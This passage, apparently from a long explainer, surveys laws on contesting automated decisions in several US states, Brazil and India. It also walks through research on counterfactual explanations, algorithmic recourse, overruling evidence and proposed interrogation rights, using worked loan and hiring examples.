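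An organisation does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider what they submit and have the power to overturn the decision. An appeal is more useful than Minnesota's right to ask a question if the person has strong evidence that the model did not use. However, there is no test for when the reviewer should overturn a decision.

The hiring rules have a wider exception. An employer that uses a tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The requirement that the tool work resembles the duty to justify inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed. An applicant could argue that a tool trained on past hiring decisions does not measure ability to do the job, so the exception does not apply. The applicant would have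 to take that argument to the California Privacy Protection Agency or the attorney general, who enforce the rules, because individuals cannot sue under them.

The California act also exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, which excludes most of a lender's information about its borrowers. It similarly exempts activity that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. If Kistler wins, Eightfold could argue that its reports are now exempt from the California act, so applicants might gain a right to dispute their data but lose some of their rights over inferences.

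### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the broadest of these laws in May 2024 and then repealed it before it took effect. The act would have covered lending, hiring, housing, insurance, education and health care. Anyone who received an adverse decision would have been told the main reasons for it and given a chance to correct the data and to appeal, with review by a person if technically feasible. Developers and the organisations using their systems would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

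Legislators first postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that the duty to prevent discrimination would compel speech. The United States Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side, and the court suspended enforcement. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Epstein Becker Green describes the remaining duties as narrower and focused on notice and disclosure.

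Even Colorado's narrower law may be delayed. The state published draft rules in August and accepted comments until 26 October. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask the court for a new order blocking enforcement.

### Brazil and India

Brazil's general data protection law, in force since 2020, gives people the right to request a review of decisions that organisations make solely by automated processing. Article 20 expressly includes decisions that define a person's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. People can therefore request a review of a profile without waiting for a refusal based on it. The organisation must also explain its criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds them, the national data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

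The law does not say that a person must carry out the review. Brazil's Congress tried to add that requirement in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. An organisation could therefore review a decision by running the same data through a second program. That might catch a calculation error, but a program with no field for rent payments still couldn't take the tenant's receipts into account.

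India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people have their data corrected, completed or erased. It also requires an organisation to ensure that data are complete and accurate if it is likely to use them to make a decision about someone. The Act gives people no right to reasons for an automated decision and no right to contest one, so anyone objecting to an inference has to argue that the organisation should not have drawn it at all.

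*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes that argument about the AI agent that infers a loan applicant's sex, and the Act offers some support. The Act limits consent to the data necessary for the stated purpose, and gives the example of a medical app that asks for a user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees, the consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to provide medical services. Arguably, a lender does not need to know an applicant's sex either.

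The comparison is imperfect, because the app collects something new while the agent only reasons from a name that the applicant supplied. The Act's definition of processing mentions collecting, using and combining data but not inferring. The lender could say that it only used the name, and the applicant could answer that it used the name for the wrong purpose. India's data protection board has not ruled on this reading, and the rules published in November 2025 postponed most organisations' duties until May 2027.

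| Law | Correction of data | Reasons | Challenge to the inference | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it covers hiring scores | Yes, before a rejection | No | Probably only if it is verifiable | Not required |
| Minnesota | Yes, followed by re-evaluation | Yes | A right to "question" the result | Not required |
| Connecticut | Yes, with re-evaluation for housing only | Yes, if feasible | A right to "question" the result, if feasible | Not required |
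| California, with the rules for 2027 | Yes | An account of the logic and the result | Correction if false; otherwise through an appeal, where offered | Only where the organisation offers an appeal |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Yes | Yes | Through an appeal against the decision | If technically feasible |
| Brazil | Yes | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | Yes, including a review of profiles | Not required |
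| India, mostly from 2027 | Yes | No | Only by the untested argument that drawing it was unlawful | Not required |

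## How do recourse and counterfactual methods work?

To tell people what would have led to a different decision, as Minnesota's law and the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling envisage, an organisation has to choose among many possible changes. The loan applicant with a score of 0.9, for example, needs another 0.486 to pass the threshold, and any one of three changes would provide it:

- 12,150 more income a year (0.486 / 0.04 = 12.15 thousand)
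- a debt ratio 9.7 percentage points lower (0.486 / 0.05)
- 2.4 more years of credit history (0.486 / 0.2)

Any combination of smaller changes that adds up to 0.486 would do the same. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to choose among the possible changes, which can lead to quite different advice for the same applicant.

### The nearest input that changes the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people the smallest change that works. A counterfactual explanation of this kind tells someone that if certain inputs had had other values, and everything else had stayed the same, the model would have produced a different score. To find those values, a computer solves this problem:

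min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's inputs and x′ for the altered inputs that the computer is searching for. The model is f, and w is its set of weights, so f_w(x′) is the model's output for the altered inputs. The target output is y′, which for the loan would be a repayment chance just above 0.8. The squared difference measures how far the model's output is from the target, and d(x, x′) measures how far the altered inputs are from the real ones. λ (lambda) sets how much the first distance matters relative to the second. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

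To find a counterfactual explanation, a computer keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for changes to a person's data. Training adjusts the weights instead of the data, but developers can use the same software for both. They can also repeat the search from different random starting points and offer people several explanations.

The method treats each input as if it could change without affecting the others. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defended this partly because they wanted people to be able to check their data for mistakes. If a clerk enters the wrong income, the length of the person's credit history doesn't change, so the assumption is reasonable for that purpose. They also thought organisations would find it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. The assumption is more of a problem when people use the explanation as advice.

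### How the distance measure decides the answer

There is no natural way to compare 12,150 more income with a wait of 2.4 years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies from person to person:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k. For income, it is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. A change of a given size therefore counts for less if the input varies widely.

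Suppose three lenders use the same formula and threshold but have different customers. The table gives the distance for each of the three single changes, and the advice is to make the change with the smallest distance.

| Lender | MAD of income, debt ratio and history | Distance for income | Distance for debt ratio | Distance for history | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000; 6 points; 3 years | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Wait 2.4 years |
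| B | 15,000; 10 points; 2 years | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Earn 12,150 more |
| C | 8,000; 12 points; 2 years | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Cut the debt ratio by 9.7 points |

The applicant gets three different answers only because the lenders' other customers differ. The answer also depends on how the changes are added up. If lender A squared each scaled change before adding them, a large change to one input would add disproportionately to the total, and the best answer would be to earn about 3,190 more, cut the debt ratio by 1.4 points and wait 1.4 years.

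Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found even larger effects when they tested a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Using an unscaled squared distance, the method found that the student would have had an average prediction with a grade average of 8.4, although American grade averages normally stop at about 4. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as a small distance. Using the MAD measure, the method kept the grade average the same and raised the exam score to 34.9. For two black students, the method also changed their race to white. This was evidence that the model used race, but it didn't show the students how they could improve their predictions.

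Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that how much an input varies across people does not show how hard it is for a particular person to change it. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, and neither figure necessarily matches the effort involved. They would rather measure the difficulty in money, time or effort, but these also differ from person to person, and the lender seldom knows them.

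### Restricting the search to feasible actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, prevent the computer from recommending changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. If a is a set of changes to the inputs x, their problem is:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. Age cannot change, education level can only rise, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. One way to measure the cost of an action is to count how many percentiles it would move an input relative to other people.

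If the problem has no solution, the computer has proved that no feasible action would lead to approval. For a formula as simple as the loan score, addition is enough to check this. Suppose that within a year people can raise their income by at most 4,000, lower their debt ratio by at most 5 points and gain a year of credit history. These changes add 0.16, 0.25 and 0.2 to the score, or 0.61 in total, so the applicant who needs 0.486 could get a loan within a year. Someone with the same income and history but a debt ratio of 40 per cent needs 0.986, which is more than all three changes together would add. The proof holds only if the limits are correct. If that person could sell a car and pay off a large loan, the limit of 5 points would be wrong.

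Ustun and colleagues used their method to audit credit models. With data on 150,000 borrowers, they compared a model trained on people of all ages with one trained only on people aged 35 and over, setting each to approve 10 per cent of people. To be approved, the median young adult would have had to move at least one input by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under the second. In another dataset, some people had no recourse because one of the model's inputs was whether they had ever defaulted on a loan, which they could not change. Using only recent defaults would solve that problem.

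Ustun and colleagues suggest including a list of feasible actions in the notices that American lenders send after a refusal. But not every feasible action is sensible. The changes their software listed for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

### When one change causes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, pointed out that changing one input often changes another. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30 per cent of their salary:

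savings = 0.3 × salary + u

where u stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. The effect of a raise can then be calculated in three steps.

1. Work out u from the present facts: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, for example $85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The recommended raise of $25,000 was two and a half times as large as necessary.

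The loan formula has a similar link, because the debt ratio is yearly repayments divided by income. The applicant repays 12,000 a year. If their income rises to 46,750, the ratio falls from 30 to 25.7 per cent and the score passes the threshold. The applicant therefore needs to earn 6,750 more, not 12,150.

Advice can also fail when changing one input changes another. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who is advised to earn more and does so by moving to a better-paid job. If the lender's model also counts length of employment, the move resets that input to zero and may lead to another refusal.

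A lender needs to know such links to take account of them. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) notes that in practice developers have to infer the causal equations from data, using further assumptions. Methods such as the one in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) therefore look for actions that will probably succeed but are not guaranteed to.

### Changing the score or the outcome

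An applicant can sometimes raise their score without becoming any more likely to repay. Someone who secretly borrows from a relative to pay off a recorded loan has a lower debt ratio on file but owes as much as before. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish between acceptance, which is a better decision, and improvement, which is a better real outcome. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies:

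P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Y = 1 is the desired outcome after the action, such as repayment, do(a) means that the person carries out the action, and γ (gamma) is the required level of confidence. Only an action on a cause of the outcome can improve it, so the method never recommends changing a symptom. In one example, a hospital admits visitors if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops might change the prediction by suppressing a symptom, but vaccination would reduce the risk of Covid.

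If the model remains accurate after people have acted, improvement also tends to lead to acceptance. If an action gives a chance γ of improvement and the model's threshold for acceptance is t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t) / (1 − t). For example, a lender with a threshold of 0.8 that recommended only actions giving a 95 per cent chance of repayment could promise at least a 75 per cent chance of approval.

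König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup tested the improvement-focused method on simulated people, so they knew the true causes. In one test, an employer predicted programmers' skill partly from their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Counterfactual explanations and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as recording more small edits, and hardly any applicants became better qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, and applicants who followed this advice became qualified, though it took more effort. The test favoured this method, because real employers rarely have a correct causal model.

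### Recommendations that lapse

Lenders regularly retrain their models on newer data, so someone who spends two years on a recommended change may find that the model has changed too. The recommendations themselves can cause such a change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rejected programmers who use software to inflate their GitHub activity. If enough of them do so, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may ignore it.

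In a test based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual or causal recommendations dropped by nearly 80 per cent after retraining. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused recommendations did not change in any of the six settings tested. But in every setting, the researchers had made it easier to manipulate the score than to improve, so the 80 per cent drop is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary lender should expect.

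Recommending real improvement does not always prevent the problem. In an example by König, Fokkema and colleagues, an employer accepts people with degrees because 55 per cent of them are qualified, which is above its threshold of 50 per cent. The people it rejects have no degree and tend to lack independence, which the employer does not record. If they all get degrees, about 18 per cent of them become qualified. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43 per cent of people with degrees are qualified, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

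According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that anyone who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the model had changed. This would protect people who had acted in good faith. But the 2022 paper on improvement argues that the promise commits the lender to a wrong decision if the change does not make repayment more likely. A lender could avoid this by promising approval only for changes that do, or it could give each recommendation an expiry date.

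### People for whom no action works

Some people can do nothing to change the result. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same type as the loan formula on two credit datasets. No feasible action would have helped 22.2 per cent of the people in one dataset and 7.4 per cent in the other.

Checking everyone in a lender's training data can miss this problem, because future applicants may differ from past ones. Lawless and colleagues instead check every possible applicant in a group, such as all those of a certain age and sex. Their method either proves that everyone in the group could get a better result or finds a set of people who could not. When they checked only the people in the training data, they overlooked people without recourse in 37 per cent of the groups in one dataset and 12 per cent in another.

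The method requires the model's formula but no personal data, so outsiders can use it on published models. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a risk tool for criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania and found groups, defined by age and sex, that could never receive a low-risk rating. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Responsiveness Verification* that the tool predicted reoffending for every male defendant under 21, whatever his criminal history. Outside auditors had missed this, even though the formula was simple and they had reviewed it periodically.

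Lawless and colleagues' method works only for linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the loan formula does. Cheon and colleagues' method can test any model by trying random feasible changes and counting how many alter the result. If 299 changes in a row fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all feasible changes would work. This does not prove that no change would work, because a rare one still might.

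Cheon and colleagues applied this test to a model that predicted whether 29,400 people in New York State would be arrested again within three years of release. For 5,084 of them, the model would still have predicted rearrest if they had had no criminal record. Cheon and colleagues describe this as 17.3 per cent of those predicted to reoffend, but it is 17.3 per cent of everyone in the data, so the correct share is probably higher. Nobody can erase past arrests, and the test was not meant as advice. It showed that for these people the prediction depended mainly on age at release and a record of drug abuse, not on their criminal history.

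Organisations may also fear that people will have too much recourse and be able to game the model. They could prevent this by removing every input that people can change, but honest applicants would then have no way to improve their result, and the model might become much less accurate. Cheon and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in models that detect automated Twitter accounts, using a scale on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the changeable inputs, performance fell from 0.76 to 0.57. They also tested 901 models that used all the inputs. The most accurate could be gamed in 60 per cent of cases, but another, with a performance of 0.73, could be gamed in about 10 per cent.

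### What the advice leaves out

Barocas and colleagues identify further assumptions that better software may not remove. One is that the inputs matter only for this decision. An applicant may learn that staying longer in the same job would lead to approval, but have good reason to leave, such as better health insurance elsewhere. Advice may also omit an input that must stay the same. Someone told only to reduce their debts might change jobs in the meantime without knowing that this counts against them.

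Another assumption is that moving in the recommended direction always helps. A complex model might favour people who have been in a job for two to four years over those who have stayed five years or more, so someone advised to stay in a job longer could stay too long. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. The changes needed for an expensive loan may differ from those needed for a cheap one, and a lender could describe the changes needed for whichever loan earns it the most.

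A lender could give an applicant better advice if it knew more about their health, family and plans, but it would have to collect a great deal of private information. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to give people more control over their lives would require them to give up some privacy. The lender could instead let people explore many possible changes and choose for themselves, but this might reveal enough about the model for someone to copy it.

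### The moral case for recourse

Huang and Grote describe two moral arguments for recourse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people need recourse to plan their lives. A person who hopes to buy a house in five years must be able to understand what lenders require, rely on those requirements staying reasonably stable, and do something about a refusal. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien base their argument on the capability approach, which judges people's situations by the real options open to them. On this view, a recommendation is valuable only if the person can carry it out, and people should have several routes to choose from.

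Neither argument requires every model to let people change every result, since an input that people cannot alter may improve accuracy or be hard to fake. Ustun and colleagues say models should provide recourse where equal opportunity laws apply, as in lending and hiring, and where people ought to have some control over the decision, as in social services. The planning argument is also a reason not to let recommendations lapse without warning, since a person who has relied on one may be worse off than with no advice.

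But recourse can give an organisation influence over how people live. König, Fokkema and colleagues warn that organisations could steer applicants towards changes that make the model more accurate or serve the organisation's own goals, even when these conflict with what the applicants want. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders might have to accept a legal duty to advise applicants in their best interests, as lawyers must for their clients.

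Even well-meant advice leaves the rule unquestioned. If a lender scored people by their friends on social media, the easiest way to get a loan might be to drop some of those friends. The tenant with six years of rent receipts could follow every recommendation to wait or pay off debts, and the lender would not learn that its formula was missing something.

An unjust or badly designed rule also weakens the case for insisting on improvement. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. They mention hiring software that favours applications with certain keywords. Adding the keywords does not make anyone better at the job, so their method would not recommend it. But a qualified applicant rejected for omitting the keywords could reasonably want to know what they are.

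## What evidence could overturn an inference?

Advice on recourse tells applicants what to change, but to contest a refusal they need evidence that the lender made a mistake. The same explanation seldom provides both. Huang and Grote point out that useful advice concerns things people can change, such as their work experience, while evidence of an unlawful decision usually concerns things they cannot easily change, such as race or age. *Transparency as design publicity* makes the related criticism that counterfactual explanations presuppose that the model's decisions are appropriate.

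How much evidence a person needs depends on what they are asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard from an overturn standard. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, and the organisation should then review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is strong enough to justify reversing the decision. Six years of rent receipts could easily justify a review of the decision to refuse the tenant without being enough to overturn it.

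### What explanations can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues examine whether counterfactual explanations and two other common kinds of explanation could justify reversing a decision. One, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a person's inputs and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show whether raising each input helps or hurts similar people. The other is an anchor, a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar people. In the loan example, the model refuses everyone with an income of 38,000 to 42,000, three to five years of credit history and a debt ratio of at least 28 per cent.

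People can compare such explanations with their own rules of thumb, such as that two very similar applicants should get the same decision, that a higher income should never count against anyone, or that certain facts should be enough for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the rule of thumb is correct and the explanation conflicts with it, the model must be wrong about someone similar to the applicant, but not that it is wrong about the applicant.

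The proof for counterfactual explanations starts with a model that refuses Ana but would approve Ben, an imaginary applicant who has almost the same inputs and deserves the same decision. If both deserve approval, the model is wrong about Ana, and if both deserve refusal, it is wrong about Ben. The proof therefore shows that the model makes an error, but not which applicant the error concerns.

The error may be only in Ben's decision, as a counterexample shows. Suppose the model has a single input, x, between 0 and 1, a person's true chance of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Ana's x is 0.2, so the model estimates 0.4 and refuses her, which is correct because her true chance is 0.2. Ben's x is 0.26, so the model estimates 0.52 and approves him, although his true chance is 0.26. If Ana complained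 about the inconsistency, the right correction would be to refuse Ben as well.

LIME can prove even less, because it can reveal a fault in a model's estimates where the decisions are right. At an x of 0.6, this model's estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise. An applicant there could correctly conclude that the estimates are faulty. But the model approves everyone with an x between 0.5 and 0.7, and they all deserve approval.

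Freiesleben and colleagues also used real data, a set of 1,000 German loan records, to produce a conflict. They trained a decision tree, a model that classifies people by applying a series of rules to their data. The tree refused someone who wanted to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME likewise showed that asking for more money helped. The researchers had not limited the tree's growth, and it was correct in only 68 per cent of the test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been correct in 70 per cent. Such an odd result seems a good enough reason to review the refusal, but it does not justify a reversal, because the tree might have been wrong to approve the larger loan.

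Not every conflict deserves a review, though. Most models make an error near most people, so a lender that reviewed a refusal whenever someone found a nearby error would have to review nearly every refusal. Even a perfect model will sometimes treat similar people differently, because any threshold separates some people who are almost identical. In the loan example, a debt ratio of 20.2 per cent leads to approval and one of 20.4 per cent to refusal.

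The loan formula raises the score for more income and a longer credit history and lowers it for more debt, as most people would expect. The tenant would not find even a weak conflict, because every explanation of the formula would look reasonable and none would mention rent.

### Discrimination, poor fit and clerical errors

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion by examining how decisions go wrong. They first discuss discrimination, using the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Behm was rejected for low-skilled service jobs, and a lawsuit alleged that the employers' algorithm used personality tests that screened out people with certain mental health conditions and had little to do with the work.

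Behm's case depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the personality test. If that is false, his test result is not what kept him from getting one. If it is true, he still has to show that his illness lowered his result and that the illness does not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that supported the last point, but another applicant with the same result and explanation might have none. Other counterfactuals need less support. If an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, that alone is a strong reason to demand that the employer revoke the decision.

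The right counterfactual can be difficult to get, because an employer can choose to disclose a harmless one, such as that another year of experience would have been enough. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant should be able to rely on any counterfactual about a forbidden characteristic, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. But an employer would have to check combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. Two characteristics with two values each therefore require three checks, five require 31, and ten require 1,023.

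An inference can also fail because a generally sound pattern does not fit the person. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation given is that he is a vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and Huang and Grote point out that people with it tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95 per cent of patients, he has some reason to think he is among the other 5 per cent.

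Yaojun could make this argument only because he happened to know about diet, iron and his own disease. The argument is also weaker than it looks, because serious forms of thalassemia can themselves cause anaemia and fatigue. He may have shown that the forecast was based on a bad reason without showing that it is wrong. That would still be enough to justify a review, in which a doctor could examine him.

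A bank might refuse Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank may have recorded the ratio wrongly, calculated it with the wrong formula or used old data. Aisha will discover the mistake if the bank's explanation happens to say that a lower ratio would have led to approval and she knows that hers is already lower, but not if it mentions her savings instead. Showing her the file would be an easier and more reliable way to find the error.

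The tenant's complaint is most like Yaojun's, because the lender's pattern may be accurate for most people with the same income, debts and credit history. But the tenant can identify the relevant fact without an explanation, and needs a way to make the lender consider it.

### Disclosed inputs, other models and what-if access

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that organisations show people the inputs used in decisions about them. This would solve Aisha's problem, but the tenant would learn only that every entry is correct and that none covers rent. That is useful to know, but it does not contradict anything in the file.

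They also want organisations to report predictive multiplicity, meaning how many equally good models would have decided differently. The lender should draw these models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, since otherwise it could pick ones that support its decision. If 38 of 100 models would have approved the tenant, the tenant has a fair argument for a review. But none of the 100 models uses rent as an input, so the tenant's objection would stand even if all of them refused the application.

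A further proposal is what-if access, which would let a person submit a limited number of altered inputs and see the model's estimate for each. Suppose that the file contains the inputs x̃ and the applicant can prove that the true inputs are x. Theorem 5 concerns a model that makes the epistemically correct decision for any inputs it receives, so that d̂ = d. If the model decides differently on the two sets of inputs, then:

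d̂(x̃) ≠ d̂(x) = d(x)

The original decision was therefore wrong. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the model is correct, but a lender could reject that assumption only by casting doubt on its own model.

What-if access would have helped the applicant whose file still listed a car loan they had paid off. They could have entered a debt ratio of 18 per cent, seen that it led to approval, and then requested the letter proving they had repaid the loan.

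The tenant has no false input to replace, but could still test the effect of counting rent as credit. Entering six years of credit history instead of four raises the score to 1.3 and the estimated chance of repayment to 0.79, just short of the threshold. The refusal would therefore be a close call if rent payments predicted repayment as well as loan payments do. The test does not prove that they do, but it might persuade a reviewer to look at the receipts carefully.

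### Evidence that the model leaves out

Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a professor who accuses a student of using AI to write an essay. The student can bring drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history, and the professor can take them into account even though no cheating detector asked for them. Such facts are overruling evidence if considering them would reverse the decision. Formally, let X be the facts the model uses and E the additional facts. For a person with the values x and e:

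d_X(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

d_X,E(x, e) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | X = x, E = e) > τ, and 0 otherwise

E is overruling evidence for this person if adding it changes the decision, that is, if d_X(x) ≠ d_X,E(x, e). In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, people with the tenant's three inputs had a 0.71 chance of repayment, and those who had also paid their rent on time for six years had a 0.85 chance. The threshold of 0.8 lies between the two figures, so the rent record is overruling evidence. The tenant can accept that the refusal was correct given the three inputs and still argue that the lender should reverse it.

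The argument rests on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947. It holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Theorem 6 applies this principle to decisions. If the lender knows the true probabilities, considering E as well as X should never increase the expected number of decisions that turn out to be wrong.

In the loan example, the theorem gives the right result. Without the rent records, the lender refuses all 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 710. With them, it approves the 300 reliable tenants, of whom 45 default, and refuses the other 700, of whom 455 would have repaid. Its errors fall from 710 to 500.

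But the proof works only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose another 1,000 applicants each have a 0.82 chance of repayment, and a new fact divides them into 500 with a 0.85 chance and 500 with a 0.79 chance. The lender now refuses the second group.

| What the lender considers | Bad loans | Wrong refusals | Errors | Errors if each bad loan counts as four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original inputs | 180 | 0 | 180 | 720 |
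| The original inputs and the new fact | 75 | 395 | 470 | 695 |

The number of errors more than doubles. But a lender with a threshold of 0.8 is treating one bad loan as equal to four wrong refusals, because among people with exactly a 0.8 chance of repaying, four repay for each one who defaults. When errors are weighted this way, the total falls and extra evidence can never be expected to raise it, so the theorem holds.

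The harder problem in practice is obtaining the estimate of 0.85. The lender has none because it has never recorded rent, and the tenant cannot calculate one from a single set of receipts. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the person must then explain why the evidence changes their chances enough, and expect the two sides to negotiate. They think a lender should be most willing to listen when its model is inaccurate or very uncertain about the person.

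The theorem also assumes that the lender knows the extra fact about everyone, whereas people will usually send only evidence that helps them. A tenant who changed jobs last year is unlikely to mention it if only 60 per cent of recent job changers repay. The principle of total evidence applies to the job change too, so a lender that agreed to consider the receipts could reasonably ask about employment. People with nothing favourable to send may also do worse. After the reliable tenants have identified themselves, the estimated chance of repayment for each of the remaining 700 applicants falls from 0.71 to 0.65.

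Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports these remedies. A person's right to express a point of view would cover extra evidence, and the right to an explanation might cover what-if access. They connect multiplicity with an introductory passage of the law under which organisations should keep the risk of error low. The CJEU has suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, which gives some support to what-if access, but it did not say that people may choose the changes themselves.

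### Queries chosen by the person

Huang and Grote would let people query the model several times, mainly so that organisations could not choose which counterfactuals to reveal. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better personality test result, and then with a different race, and rule out each suspicion in turn. He would not have to settle for the unhelpful answer that a doctorate would have got him the job.

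But people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about their life than the doctor but doesn't know which part of it matters. To help, Huang and Grote propose case workers who understand the law, the statistics and the model. A case worker who learned of Behm's medical history and his job reports could suggest asking about the personality test. Organisations could also publish a short description of the model that lists the inputs that matter most on average. If only a few queries were allowed, the person and the case worker would have to choose between testing the most likely suspicions and covering as many kinds of input as possible.

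No number of queries will reveal how the model treats a fact it does not use, but a case worker could still help the tenant. The worker might know from experience that other applicants had won reviews with rent receipts, or that the lender had once recorded rent.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes "counterfactual interrogation rights", a legal right to question the model under fixed rules, meant to let people test what they have been told. Stewart describes five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no explanation, have no way to test the explanation they get, or have evidence but nobody to hear it. A reviewer may hear the evidence but have no standard for deciding, or may uphold the challenge without correcting anything. Most laws address only the lack of an explanation.

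After an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. For each version, they would see the score, a margin of uncertainty and their rank among other applicants. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, there would be a legal presumption in the person's favour.

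Regulators would list changes that should not matter, such as the spelling of a name or the format of a date. A change would give grounds for an appeal if it met any of four conditions:

- It reversed the decision.
- It moved the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moved the rank by more than 5 points when the person was within 10 points of the threshold.
- It was one of at least three changes that fitted a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for words associated with age.

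The organisation would then have to justify the difference or lose the appeal. Stewart presents the numbers as a starting point for regulators. The 15-point limit is meant to exceed random variation, which Stewart estimates at 2 to 5 points from informal tests.

Stewart illustrates the procedure with Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 when the employer requires 0.60.

| Change to Maria's application | New score |
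|---|---|
| Graduation in 2011 instead of 1991 | 0.71 |
| "Michael Gordon" instead of "Maria Gonzalez" | 0.58 |
| "Extensive full-stack" instead of "25 years enterprise" | 0.64 |
| "Spring Boot, REST" instead of "J2EE, SOAP" | 0.69 |

Maria's name is the detail that most clearly should not matter, although changing it would not have got her through. The employer has a better answer to the last change, because Spring Boot and REST are newer technologies, not just new words for the old ones, and it could say that it needs people who know them. Stewart leaves such disputes to an independent adjudicator, who would decide whether the change should have been irrelevant and whether the employer's reason is good enough.

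This remedy would do little for the tenant, whose complaint is that the model leaves out something relevant. Interrogation rights reveal when a model's output depends on something it shouldn't. The loan formula contains no names or dates of birth, and it gives the same score whether applicants state their income by the month or by the year. Reducing the debt ratio to 20 per cent would reverse the decision, but the lender could easily justify treating people with less debt differently.

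### Decisions as arguments

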